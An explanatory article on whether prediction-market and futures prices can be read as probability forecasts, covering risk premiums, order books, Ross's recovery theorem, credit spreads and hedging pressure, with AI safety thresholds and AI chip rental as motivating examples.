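# Can market prices be read as probability forecasts? Risk premiums, thin markets and safety thresholds

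## What it means to read a price as a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, each of which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best known. Trading on the exchanges supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's draft rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). News outlets routinely report the prices as odds. On 3 December 2026, for example, EconoTimes' *Fed rate traders price December increase on Kalshi market* (2026) gave a "93.1% chance" that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its interest rate six days later. That figure came from the prices at which people were trading on Kalshi, not from a forecaster.

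The difference between price and probability may matter little in a news item, but it matters more when a rule depends on the price. A rule might, for example, oblige an AI developer to take a precaution once a contract on some dangerous capability passes 10 cents. If 10 cents corresponds to a 4% chance in one month and a 12% chance in another, the rule will take effect at the wrong times.

### What the contracts pay

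US inflation is a convenient example because the event recurs every month and a government agency settles it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the change in the Consumer Price Index (CPI) over the previous twelve months, to one decimal place. Kalshi's *YOYCPI*, the terms of a contract on that figure, lets the exchange list a separate question at every tenth of a percentage point, such as whether the figure will be above 3.9%, above 4.0% or above 4.1%. Prices move in steps of one cent, and trading stops at 8:29 a.m. on the day of the release.

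A futures contract on the same figure would work differently. Two people agree today on a number, say 3.8%, and once the BLS publishes the actual figure, one pays the other the difference. Kalshi plans to launch CPI futures in December 2026. 财联社's *从押注大选到交易通胀* (2026) reported that the existing all-or-nothing contracts attract mainly small private traders, while institutions want gains and losses that grow with the size of the move in inflation. The Chicago exchange CME tried CPI futures in 2004 and gave up in 2006.

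An option pays the amount by which the figure exceeds a fixed level, called the strike, and nothing if the figure falls short. The buyer pays for the option up front and cannot lose more than that price. The table compares what the three contracts pay, excluding any upfront payment, at $1 per percentage point for the futures contract and the option.

| Published inflation | Event contract, "above 4.0%" | Futures contract agreed at 3.8% | Option with a strike of 4.0% |
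|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | $0 | −$0.30 | $0 |
| 4.0% | $0 | +$0.20 | $0 |
| 4.1% | $1 | +$0.30 | $0.10 |
| 5.0% | $1 | +$1.20 | $1.00 |

A futures price is at best an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A futures price of 3.8% is compatible with 5% inflation being either impossible or a real danger. An event contract concerns the probability of crossing a single threshold.

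Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) point out in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* that event contracts are closely related to options. A trader can build an event contract from options. A trader who buys ten of the options in the table at a strike of 4.0% and sells ten at 4.1% receives nothing if inflation is 4.0% or lower and exactly $1 if it is 4.1% or higher.

A set of event contracts with neighbouring thresholds shows how likely different outcomes are, which a futures price does not. Diercks and colleagues take two contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rate, one priced at 40 cents for a rate above 4.0% and the other at 22 cents for a rate above 4.25%, and read the difference as an 18% chance that the rate lands in between. Angelini (2026) does the same for monthly inflation in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*. The contract with the highest threshold gives a tail probability,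 which is the probability of a rare, extreme outcome, such as inflation above some high level.

Robinhood's *Inflation in November 2026 (CPI YoY)* page offers contracts on the inflation figure due on 10 December 2026. Some months before the release, "above 3.5%" was priced at 85 cents, "above 4.0%" at 16 cents and "above 4.1%" at 5 cents. Read as probabilities, these prices imply a 69% chance (85 − 16) of a figure from 3.6% to 4.0%, an 11% chance (16 − 5) of exactly 4.1%, and a 5% chance of anything higher.

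### The dollar behind each pair, and the order book

Event contracts are created in pairs. In an example from Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts*, one person pays 60 cents for the Yes side and another pays 40 cents for the No side. The combined dollar goes to whichever of them turns out to be right, so it always covers the payout, and neither trader can owe more than they put in. Polymarket does the same with digital tokens, turning each dollar into one Yes token and one No token.

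The two prices look like a probability and its complement because the same dollar backs both sides. If both sides together cost 95 cents, anyone could buy them for a certain 5-cent profit, and people would keep doing so until the gap closed. The dollar of collateral guarantees payment and makes the prices add up, but it covers a 90–10 split as well as a 60–40 split, so it has no bearing on whether the split is right.

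The split comes from an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and to sell. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* gives an example in which the best offer to buy Yes (the bid) is 71 cents and the best offer to sell it (the ask) is 74 cents. An offer to buy Yes at 71 cents is also an offer to sell No at 29 cents, because either way the Yes side pays 71 cents of the dollar and the No side pays the rest. Buying both sides immediately would therefore cost 74 plus 29 cents, or $1.03. The extra 3 cents is the bid-ask spread, the cost of trading at once instead of waiting.

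It isn't obvious which number in a market to call "the price". Polymarket displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask. If the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40 cents, it shows 37%, although nobody is offering to trade at 37 cents. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, it shows the last trade price instead, which may be old.

### Price, belief and frequency

Polymarket's documentation describes the price as the market's belief in the probability of an outcome. A market has no beliefs, and the phrase conflates three quantities that can differ. The first is the price itself, which anyone can look up and which is 16 cents for the contract on inflation above 4.0%. The second is the average belief, meaning the mean of the probabilities that the contract's traders would each give if asked, which nobody observes directly. The third is the share of contracts trading at 16 cents that end up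 paying out. This can be observed only after many contracts have settled, and only for a group of contracts that somebody has decided to treat as alike.

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events happen. Prices are calibrated if events priced at 10 cents happen about 10% of the time, events at 70 cents about 70% of the time, and so on. In *Makers and Takers*, Whelan, Bürgi and Deng found that Kalshi contracts priced below 10 cents are poorly calibrated.

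Prices can be perfectly calibrated as a group even when every one of them is wrong. Suppose half of all 10-cent contracts are on events that cannot happen and the other half are on events with a one-in-five chance. About 10% of the events will happen, which matches the price, but none of them had a 10% chance. A good record over many contracts is therefore evidence about the next contract only to the extent that that contract resembles them.

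The economist Charles Manski asked in 2004 what logical basis there was for treating the price of an all-or-nothing contract as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with a model in which the price equals the traders' average belief. The model depends on assumptions, and treating the average belief as the event's probability requires further assumptions.

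### The argument in five premises

Kalshi argues that a contract with a 40% chance of paying $1 is worth 40 cents on average. If it trades for less, people who notice can profit by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up. Angelini lists conditions that this reasoning depends on: traders who are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs, competition, no fees, and enough standing orders to trade against. A full statement of the argument also needs conditions on the contract and the event, because Angelini's cover only the trading.

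1. **A dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not the event happens.** If it is worth more in one case, the price includes a payment for insurance and misses the probability even when every trader knows it.
2. **Trading turns differing beliefs into their average.** If it does not, the price may reflect how much money stands behind each view more than what traders think on the whole.
3. **Trading is cheap and deep enough for anyone who sees an error to correct it.** If it is not, a wrong price can persist because correcting it costs more than it earns.
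4. **The contract measures the event of interest, and the holder of the winning side will get the money.** If either part is false, the price is at best the probability of something else.
5. **Nobody changes the event in response to the price.** If somebody does, the price becomes one of the causes of the outcome it should forecast.

The conclusion is that the price equals the real-world probability, the chance that the event happens given the available information. This conclusion assumes, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz do, that each trader's belief is a noisy signal of the truth, with errors that cancel when enough people trade. The errors won't cancel if traders all rely on the same faulty inflation model, and the chance to profit from a mistake helps only if someone notices the mistake.

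### The inflation contract against the premises

High inflation hurts bondholders, so a bondholder might sensibly pay 16 cents for a contract that pays $1 if inflation is high, even if that happens only 12% of the time. Homeowners similarly pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back in claims. Wolfers and Zitzewitz rule this out by assuming that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the contract. Diercks and colleagues, who don't make that assumption, call the numbers they extract from prices risk-neutral probabilities, meaning the probabilities that prices would imply if traders did not care about risk. They warn that risk premiums may distort these numbers.

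In its draft rule, the CFTC values prediction markets both because people can use them to hedge and because their prices carry information about the probability of the event. These two benefits are somewhat in tension, because hedging is one of the things that move a price away from the probability, unless the hedgers on the two sides happen to balance.

When traders disagree, the price in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simplest model is the plain average of their beliefs only if wealth and belief are unrelated. If the traders who expect high inflation are also richer, their beliefs affect the price more.

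How easily traders can correct a wrong price depends on the orders available to trade against. In Kalshi's example order book, 5,010 Yes contracts are on sale at 74 cents. A trader convinced that the true chance is 80% could buy them all for about $3,700 and expect to gain about $300 before fees, and the purchase would push the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 73% can't expect to profit by buying at 74 cents or selling at the 71-cent bid. That bid is for 75,000 contracts, so a trader who wanted to push the price below it would have to stake about $21,750, or 29 cents per contract.

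Robinhood's inflation page showed an uncorrected pricing error. "Above 4.1%" was priced at 5 cents and "above 4.3%" at 6 cents, although any figure above 4.3% is also above 4.1%. If both prices were available to trade, buying Yes on the first and No on the second would have cost 99 cents and returned at least $1 whatever the inflation figure was. A one-cent gain, before fees and with the money tied up for months, is hardly worth the effort of trading. But one cent is a fifth of the 5-cent price, so the error matters to a reader who wants to know the tail probability.

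The contract's wording opens a gap of its own. Kalshi's terms settle on the one-decimal figure and ignore revisions made after the contract expires, so a rise of 4.04% becomes 4.0% and "above 4.0%" pays nothing. The terms also cover the case in which no figure is available at expiration. The exchange then computes

(last available index ÷ index twelve months before that)^(13/12) − 1.

If the last available index was 4.0% above its level a year earlier, the formula gives about 4.3%, so Yes on "above 4.0%" pays out even though no published figure exceeded 4.0%. This is unlikely to happen, and even less likely for the November 2026 contract, because Robinhood describes an extended deadline if a government shutdown delays the data.

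Inflation contracts fit the last premise well, because few people could move the CPI to win a bet and, according to Robinhood's page, employees of the source agency can't trade. A contract on one person's decision is easier to manipulate, because that person could trade first and decide afterwards. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rule, notes that the regulator favours sports contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions. Interest-rate decisions fall between the two cases, because the committee that sets the rate can look up the 93.1% before it votes.

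### Why people use the prices anyway

Diercks and colleagues observe that survey answers contain no risk premium because respondents face no financial consequences. But that also means respondents may stick to old forecasts or give answers that protect their reputations. Surveys also appear only on a schedule, about every six weeks for the New York Fed's survey of market expectations. In a market, a trader who is right when the price is wrong earns money, and can act within minutes of the news. For example, the Kalshi price of a July 2025 rate cut rose to 25 cents after remarks by two Federal Reserve governors, then fell when the June employment report was stronger than expected.

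The price of the December 2026 rate rise moved in a similar way. On 8 November, EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 75% chance of higher Fed rate band in December* (2026) reported a price of 75% for the same outcome, about 18 points below the 3 December figure. Some of that increase may reflect greater demand for protection against higher rates rather than a greater chance of them, but the two prices alone are not enough to determine how much.

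## Why a price can differ from the chance of the event: the risk premium

People value an extra dollar more when they have just lost money. High inflation erodes the value of bonds, so a bondholder might pay 16 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if inflation is high, even if the chance of that is only 12%. Premise 1 excluded this effect. Without that premise, the price equals the probability multiplied by a weight for what a dollar is worth in that outcome, and for rare disasters the weight can account for most of the price.

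### Weighting the probability

Suppose the real-world probability of an event is p. An extra dollar has a value today of m1 in the outcome where the event happens and m0 in the outcome where it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 only if the event happens is then worth p × m1, and one that pays $1 only if it doesn't is worth (1 − p) × m0. Economists call these amounts state prices, where a state is one of the ways things can turn out. Chen and Kay (2026), in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, trace the idea to Kenneth Arrow, who imagined securities that pay one unit in a single state and nothing in the others.

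Anyone who owns both contracts has a certain dollar, so the two state prices add up to the price of a certain dollar. Dividing the first by that sum gives the risk-neutral probability:

q = p·m1 / (p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0)

On Kalshi or Polymarket, the collateral already makes Yes and No add up to $1, so q is roughly the quoted price. The match is inexact because traders' money earns little or nothing until settlement, which is why *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) treats prices as discounted probabilities.

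Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a dollar is worth three times as much to traders if it happens as if it doesn't. The probability implied by the price, q, is then (0.05 × 3) / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.15 / 1.10, or 13.6%. If a dollar is instead worth half as much when the event happens, q is 0.025 / 0.975, or 2.6%. In both cases q differs from the actual chance, even if every trader knows that chance is 5%.

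m1 and m0 affect q only through their ratio, which multiplies the odds: q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × m1/m0. The table shows the price in cents for each probability.

| Real-world probability | Dollar worth half as much | Dollar worth 1.1 times as much | Dollar worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| 20% | 11.1 | 21.6 | 42.9 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
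| 90% | 81.8 | 90.8 | 96.4 |

For a rare event, the price is close to the probability times the ratio, so a ratio of three makes the price nearly three times the probability. For a likely event, the same ratio raises the Yes price by only a few percent but lowers the No price by a large percentage. A 10-cent price corresponds to a 4% chance if the ratio is about 2.7 and to a 12% chance if it is about 0.8.

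Informed traders can profit from the gap only by taking a risk. In the first example, someone who buys No at 86.4 cents collects 95 cents on average, a return of 10%, but loses the whole stake one time in twenty, just when money is scarce. The 10% is the risk premium, and a trader who knows the true probability may still choose not to make the trade.

### Which events carry a premium

Who wins an Oscar affects the finances of a film studio and hardly anyone else. The studio's owners might want to insure against losing, but thousands of other people can each take a small part of the other side of that bet without noticeably increasing their own financial risk. Competition among them drives the premium towards zero. A dollar is worth about the same to them whoever wins, so m1 is about equal to m0, and q is about equal to p.

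Chen and Kay give the general rule that an asset's premium depends on how its return moves together with the value of a dollar. For an event contract the rule becomes

q − p = p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / (average value of m).

If the event doesn't affect general wealth, the right-hand side is zero, however uncertain the event is. A depression, a war or a pandemic makes nearly everyone poorer, so nobody can spread the loss across people it doesn't affect, and whoever bears it charges for doing so.

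It is harder to say how large the charge should be. A standard textbook model makes the value of an extra dollar proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures aversion to risk. With γ = 3, an ordinary recession that lowers consumption by 3% makes a dollar worth about 1.1 times as much, so a contract that pays $1 in such a recession would cost 5.5 cents if the chance were 5%. Consumption would have to fall by 31% to make a dollar worth three times as much, or by about 10% if γ were 10. Economists don't agree on γ. *The Recovery Theorem* (Ross, 2015) reports that estimates for the economy as a whole range from two or three to 500, depending on the model and the data. At 500, a fall of about 0.2% would triple the value of a dollar. Some estimates are so high because US stocks have beaten bonds by more than models with modest risk aversion can explain.

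Even the sign of the risk premium can be unclear. High inflation hurts bondholders but helps people with fixed-rate mortgages, and it may come with a boom or a slump. A contract on high inflation could therefore carry a positive premium in one year and a negative one in another.

The ratio can also change while the event's chance stays the same, or the two can move in opposite directions and leave the price unchanged. A price of 13.6 cents fits both a 5% chance with a ratio of 3 and a 9.5% chance with a ratio of 1.5. *Beneath the VIX* (2026) points out that when the probability of a stock market fall priced into options is constant, the real-world probability and the value of money after a fall need not be. The same ambiguity affects inflation contracts. Angelini interprets their response to recent inflation news mainly as a change in perceived inflation risk, but a bad inflation figure could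 raise both the chance of more inflation and the price people will pay for protection.

In practice, m belongs to the people who trade the contract, although we have so far treated it as belonging to people in general. If a trader could reproduce an event contract's payoff by trading something else, such as a stock, the price of that asset would fix the contract's price. Dalen (2025), in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, notes that this is impossible before the event resolves. Prices elsewhere then limit the contract's price to a range, and the attitudes of the contract's own traders determine where in the range it falls.

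Bitcoin allows a partial check, because Polymarket lists contracts on whether its price will pass a stated level, and the exchange Binance lists options that imply a risk-neutral probability of the same event. If both groups of traders had the same beliefs and valued a dollar in the same way, the two numbers would agree whatever the size of the risk premium. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compared them for three contracts and found a gap that took about four hours to halve. Polymarket's price was too high mainly for unlikely outcomes. The two platforms could have different risk adjustments, but the paper also lists two other possible explanations: small traders overpay for long shots, and there is too little capital to exploit the difference. Three contracts are too few to choose between these explanations. The paper also calculates the option-implied probability with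 the Black–Scholes formula, a simplified model of how prices move.

### A whole distribution from option prices

Option prices can be used to calculate a risk-neutral probability for every outcome, not only for crossing one threshold. In an invented example, options that pay $1 for each percentage point of inflation above the strike cost 5.2 cents at a strike of 3.9%, 2.4 cents at 4.0% and 0.8 cents at 4.1%. A trader who buys one option at 3.9%, sells two at 4.0% and buys one at 4.1% pays a net 5.2 − 4.8 + 0.8 = 1.2 cents.

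If inflation is 3.9% or lower, none of the options pays. If it is exactly 4.0%, only the first pays, giving the trader 10 cents. If it is 4.1% or higher, the payments cancel. At 4.5%, for example, the trader receives 60 cents and 40 cents on the two purchased options and owes 100 cents on the two sold. The package therefore pays only when inflation is exactly 4.0%. Ten packages cost 12 cents and pay $1 in that state, so its state price is 12 cents. Ignoring interest, its risk-neutral probability is 12%.

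Breeden and Litzenberger published the general version in 1978. If C(K) is the price of an option with strike K, then as the gap between strikes shrinks, the cost of the package per dollar of payoff approaches the second derivative of C with respect to K, which is the density of state prices at K. The result doesn't depend on a theory of how inflation or stock prices behave, but calculating the density requires accurate prices at closely spaced strikes, because taking differences twice magnifies small errors.

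Ross applied the method to options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, using a bank's quotes for 27 April 2011. State prices for a given date should add up to today's price of a dollar guaranteed on that date, so the calculation can be checked by comparing the interest rate they imply with actual rates. The implied rate was a reasonable 1.85% at one year but 7.93% at three years, well above actual rates at the time. Ross attributed the discrepancy to the crude method of calculating state prices from the quotes.

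### Can the real-world probability be recovered?

Each state price is a probability multiplied by a value, so neither factor can be calculated from the price alone. Economists had usually estimated the probability from past returns, or assumed a formula for risk aversion, and then solved for the other factor. Ross proposed to avoid both approaches by using more prices. His method uses today's price of a dollar in each future state, as well as what such a dollar would cost if the economy were already in some other state.

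Take an economy that is either normal or in a slump, where a dollar is worth three times as much in a slump. From normal times there is a 5% chance of a slump next year, and from a slump there is a 50% chance that it continues. If people are equally happy to have money now or later, other things equal, the state prices are these:

| State now | $1 next year if normal | $1 next year if slump | $1 next year for certain |
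|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0.95 | $0.15 | $1.10 |
| Slump | $0.17 | $0.50 | $0.67 |

An analyst who sees only the prices wants the probabilities. Let z be the value of a dollar in normal times relative to a dollar in a slump, and δ the common discount for waiting a year. Multiplying the slump price by z in the top row, and dividing the normal price by z in the bottom row, removes the effect of risk. Each row should then add up to δ, because probabilities add up to one:

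0.95 + 0.15z = δ  
0.167/z + 0.50 = δ

The only positive solution is z = 1/3 and δ = 1. Multiplying the 15-cent price by 1/3 gives 5%, the true chance of a slump, compared with a risk-neutral probability of 13.6%.

With more states, the same problem becomes Pz = δz, where P is the table of state prices. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one solution with all values positive. Ross's theorem therefore gives a unique set of probabilities if prices allow no riskless profit, the economy can eventually get from any state to any other, and the table doesn't change over time. It also assumes transition independence, which means that each state has a single number, and the relative value of a dollar depends only on the ratio between the numbers for the state the economy leaves and the state it enters.

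The prices in the example look strange because a guaranteed future dollar costs $1.10 in normal times and 67 cents in a slump, which means interest rates of −9% and +50%. The analyst could find z because these rates differ. Ross proves that if the interest rate is the same in every state, the method returns the risk-neutral probabilities. Recovery from a finite set of states therefore depends on interest rates varying in the right way, even when the question is about a stock-market crash.

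The main objection concerns permanent losses. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016) argue in *Misspecified Recovery* that, judging by the evidence on asset prices, the recovered probabilities would differ substantially from the actual ones. Suppose instead that the example has a 5% chance of disaster every year, regardless of the year before, and that each disaster lowers consumption permanently and triples the value of a dollar. Both rows of the table now contain $0.95 and $0.15. A certain dollar costs the same in both, so the only solution is z = 1, and the method gives a 13.6% chance of disaster instead of the true 5%.

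Borovička and colleagues show more generally that prices determine how investors discount each state only up to a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. Permanent shocks to the economy add such a component to how investors value money. Ross's assumption makes this component constant, so the "recovered" probabilities include any compensation for permanent risk.

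Borovička and colleagues find the same failure when investors have recursive preferences, a common model in which people care about a new state's prospects as well as their consumption in it. Ross says in a footnote that these preferences satisfy transition independence. Borovička and colleagues work through a case in which the preferences generally don't satisfy it, and in which the method gives too much probability to states with poor prospects. Their algebra seems decisive, because the discount for entering a state depends on what investors expected beforehand, which a ratio of one number per state can't in general express.

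The method has also done badly in practice. In Jackwerth and Menner (2017), *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?*, the distributions recovered from S&P 500 options were incompatible with the returns that followed, even with economically reasonable constraints added. According to the study, this was partly due to numerical instability. Ross's own estimates show some of this instability. Quarterly data gave a δ of 1.0018, which would mean that people prefer to wait for their money, while monthly data gave 0.9977. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops the assumption that the table is the same at every date, but requires either prices for more future dates than there are states or a formula for the value of money with few enough unknowns.

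Estimating the probability from prices therefore requires either an assumption about how people value money or evidence from outside the market about how often the event happens. Some policymakers prefer to use the risk-neutral number. Borovička and colleagues cite a 2012 speech in which Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued for basing policy on it.

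### How large the premium is for rare losses

Analysts usually measure the premium by comparing the cost of protection with an independent estimate of the loss it covers. An investor in a catastrophe bond, for example, puts up money that an insurer may keep if a hurricane above a stated strength hits Florida. In return, the investor earns a yearly spread on top of the ordinary interest rate. A modelling firm estimates the expected loss by simulating thousands of hurricane seasons. If the spread is 6% and the modelled loss is 2% a year, investors receive three times the loss they expect to bear.

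A Florida hurricane barely changes the wealth of an investor with holdings all over the world, so the formula's m1/m0 should be close to one, and that multiple is not a measure of it. A large multiple would more likely reflect a small pool of specialist investors, distrust of the model, or the difficulty of selling the bond before it matures. If investors wanted 1.5 percentage points for that difficulty, for instance, only 2.5 of the 4 points would be left for risk.

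A stock-market crash affects nearly all investors at once. They can insure against one by buying far out-of-the-money puts, which are options that pay out only after a deep fall. In Ross's 2011 data, the lowest range of outcomes was a fall of more than about 32% within six months. The state price for that range, meaning the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the outcome occurs, was 2.3 cents. Ross then resampled monthly S&P 500 returns from 1960 to 2010 to build 5,000 artificial half-years, and only four of them (0.08%) contained such a fall. The price was almost thirty times that frequency. If that frequency were the true probability, a buyer of the protection would have lost about 97% of the purchase price on average.

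Ross's method puts the real-world probability at 1.2%. On that estimate, the premium only doubles the price, and the remaining factor of 15 comes from traders who thought a crash was much more likely than the historical record suggested. The buyer would then lose about 48% on average. The objections to the method make this split unreliable, but the historical figure has weaknesses too. Drawing months independently breaks up the runs of bad months that produce large falls, and four cases in 5,000 give little information about events too rare to appear in the sample.

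Illiquidity, the difficulty of trading quickly at a fair price, is unlikely to explain much of this gap, because index options trade in very large volumes. Even if trading costs made up half of the 2.3 cents, the rest would be about 14 times the historical frequency. Heavy demand for puts is a more plausible additional cause. Ross mentions the view that investors who want to protect their shares bid up the price of puts beyond what expected volatility would justify.

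Someone who buys a company's bond in effect also sells a put, because they lose money if the firm's value falls too far. The spread between the bond's interest rate and a safe rate pays them for this risk. If bondholders lose 60% of their money in a default, a spread of 0.77% a year offsets the losses from a default rate of about 1.3% a year, or 8.6% over seven years.

That last figure is the one that bond prices implied for companies rated A, a fairly safe grade, according to Ong's (2005) *Editor's Letter*. Moody's, the rating agency, estimated from historical data that only about 0.9% of such companies default within seven years. Hull, Predescu and White describe the implied probability as almost ten times the historical one in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, the article that the letter introduced. If risk explained the whole gap, a dollar would have to be worth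 about ten times as much when an A-rated company defaults as when it doesn't, which is hard to believe of a typical single default. If half of the spread compensated for illiquidity, the implied probability would fall to about 4.4%, still five times the historical frequency.

A much longer record gives a smaller multiple. *Corporate Bond Default Risk* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2010) covers defaults on US nonfinancial bonds from 1866 to 2008, drawn partly from a nineteenth-century business newspaper. On average, 1.5% of the market defaulted each year. Assuming that investors lost half their money in a default, the yearly loss was 0.75%. The average spread was 1.53%, about twice that loss. The long period matters because it includes disasters that recent samples lack, such as the defaults between 1873 and 1875, after the railroad boom, which added up to 36% of the market.

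The multiples of ten and two reflect similar excesses of spread over expected loss. Under the 60% assumption, the excess was about 0.7 percentage points for A-rated bonds and about 0.8 for the market as a whole. The A-rated multiple is much larger because the expected loss is tiny. The excesses would be similar if a good part of each were a roughly fixed charge for holding something hard to sell, and Giesecke and colleagues conclude that factors such as illiquidity largely drive spreads. They found that spreads neither predicted default rates nor responded to them. At the extreme, illiquidity could account for the entire excess in their data, leaving no payment for risk.

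Credit default swaps reduce this problem. A swap works much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly rate, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Neither side has to find or pay for the bond, so illiquidity affects swap rates less than bond spreads. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) compared swap rates for 505 US companies between 2002 and 2015 with expected losses based on Moody's Analytics estimates of default probability. The paper defined the premium as the part of the swap rate above the expected loss.

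The median premium per dollar of expected loss rose from 75 cents in March 2005 to $9.70 in January 2009, during the financial crisis. A swap rate of 1% a year would have corresponded to an expected loss of about 0.57% in 2005 and 0.09% in 2009. Applying the 2005 correction in 2009 would have overstated the expected loss about sixfold.

The premium also varied between companies. It was $1.40 per dollar of expected loss for companies with the safest rating, rose to $4.00 for those just below investment grade, and fell to $2.10 for those closest to default. The median was $8.50 for utilities and 64 cents for financial firms. Some of this variation may be error in the estimated default probabilities, because an estimate that is too low makes the premium look larger.

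Illiquidity is still part of the swap premium. Berndt and colleagues include a measure of it among the variables that help to explain the rates, but they don't give a single figure for its share. The premium tended to be higher when consumer sentiment was low and markets were in distress, even after they allowed for changes in expected losses, which is hard to explain by a fixed cost of trading. They argue that less money is available to bear risk of any kind in a crisis, so investors charge more to bear it, even for safe companies.

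When the expected loss was 10% higher, the swap rate was only 5.4% higher on average, so a doubling of the expected loss went with a rise of about 45% in the rate. This relationship was also loose. A typical company's ratio of swap rate to expected loss could be anywhere from 44% to 226% of the value predicted from this relationship.

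## What a futures price says about a future price, with computing power as the test

A futures price is an amount of money, not a probability, but reading it as a forecast raises the same difficulty as reading a swap rate as an expected loss. Two traders agree today on a price for June. If nobody wanted payment for bearing risk, competition would bring that price to the average of the prices June might bring. In general,

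futures price = expected later price + futures premium.

Suppose traders expect the hourly rent of an AI chip to average $5.00 in June, and the June futures price is $4.80. The futures premium, which is the futures price minus the expected price, is then −20 cents. As a forecast, $4.80 is 20 cents too low, and a buyer who holds the contract until June gains 20 cents on average. Many economists define the premium as the buyer's average gain, which reverses the sign, so a "positive risk premium" in their papers usually means that the futures price is below the expected price.

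### Hedgers, speculators and the wider economy

John Maynard Keynes gave the classic account of the premium in *A Treatise on Money* (1930). A farmer with wheat in the ground loses money if the price falls before the harvest, and can avoid that risk by selling futures. Speculators, who have no wheat to protect, will buy those futures only if they expect to gain, so the futures price has to be below the price they expect. Keynes called this normal backwardation. In *Value and Capital* (1939), John Hicks added a reason to expect more hedgers to sell futures than to buy them. Producers have usually committed to production by the time they hedge, while users can often still decide to buy less.

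Later economists dropped the assumption that hedgers mostly sell. A baker who has promised bread at a fixed price wants to buy wheat futures. If bakers want to buy more than farmers want to sell, speculators have to sell the difference, and they need a futures price above the expected price of wheat at delivery. Economists call this more general theory hedging pressure.

A small model gives the size of the effect. Let F be the futures price, E the expected later price and σ² the variance of that later price. Hedgers on balance want to sell H units. Each of N speculators buys more when the average gain E − F is larger and less when the price is more variable, so that each buys (E − F)/(aσ²), where a measures dislike of risk. Purchases have to equal sales, which gives

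F − E = −aσ²H / N.

The premium is negative if hedgers are net sellers and positive if they are net buyers (H is then negative). Its size grows with price variability and shrinks as more speculators enter the market, so a new market with few speculators should have larger premiums than an old one.

The evidence for hedging pressure is mixed. *Hedging Pressure Effects in Futures Markets* (De Roon, Nijman and Veld, 2000) studied 20 markets and found that hedgers' net positions helped explain futures returns, including positions in related markets. *The Fundamentals of Commodity Futures Returns* (Gorton, Hayashi and Rouwenhorst, 2013) studied 31 commodities between 1971 and 2010 and found that premiums varied with inventory levels, but did not find that traders' positions were an important determinant. Knowing who is hedging is therefore a reason to expect the premium to be positive or negative,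 but a poor basis for calculating how much to adjust the futures price.

In the model, enough speculators would eliminate the premium. But as with event contracts, a premium remains when the price moves with everyone's wealth. Copper, for example, is expensive in booms and cheap in slumps, so buyers of copper futures tend to lose money when an extra dollar matters most to them. They therefore want a futures price below the expected copper price.

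### Why storage matters

Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel today, interest is 5% a year and storing a barrel for a year costs $3. A trader can borrow the money, buy a barrel and keep it for a year at a total cost of $76.50. If the one-year futures price were $80, the trader could also sell a futures contract and make a risk-free profit of $3.50 a barrel. Traders would keep doing this until the gap closed, so $76.50 is an upper limit on the futures price, whatever they expect oil to cost next year.

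The lower limit is looser. A refinery keeps oil in its tanks because running out would stop production, and it won't sell that oil just to buy it back a little cheaper later. Economists call the benefit of having the goods at hand the convenience yield. For a storable good,

futures price = today's price + interest + storage cost − convenience yield.

Expectations do not appear in this equation, but they affect both prices. People who expect oil to become more expensive store more of it now, which raises today's price and the futures price together. The futures price then adds little information about the future beyond what is already in today's price. Gold is an extreme case, because it is cheap to store and the world has large stocks of it. A one-year gold futures price is close to today's price plus a year's interest.

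Electricity is different, because nobody can buy large amounts of power in January and keep them for August. The August price in January can be double the current price without giving anyone a riskless profit, so nothing except expectations and the premium holds it in place. Bessembinder and Lemmon (2002), in *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets*, worked out the premium for a market made up of power producers and the retailers who buy from them and sell to households at a fixed price. In their model

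forward price − expected price = α × variance + γ × skewness,

where α is negative and γ is positive. (A forward contract is a private version of a futures contract. Skewness is large when a price has a long upper tail, so that spikes are more likely than equally deep falls.)

In mild weather, retailers tend to sell more power when the wholesale price is higher, which partly offsets their higher costs. Producers then need protection more than retailers do, so on balance they sell forward and push the forward price below the expected wholesale price. When demand nears the limit of what power stations can supply, the cost of extra power climbs steeply, and one hot afternoon can cost a retailer the profits of many ordinary days. Retailers then buy protection and push the forward price above the expected one. The premium can therefore change sign with the season. Bessembinder and Lemmon's preliminary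 data fitted this pattern, with the largest premiums in summer.

Longstaff and Wang (2004) found significant premiums in PJM, a large power market in the eastern United States, and these varied with the hour of the day. *Market Efficiency and Risk Premia in Short-Term Forward Prices* (Haugom and Ullrich, 2012) used later data from the same market and found that the forward price had moved towards an unbiased forecast as the market developed. It also found that the estimates of α and γ were unstable. Neither result helps someone interpret the price in a market's first years.

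### How interest-rate and oil futures have done

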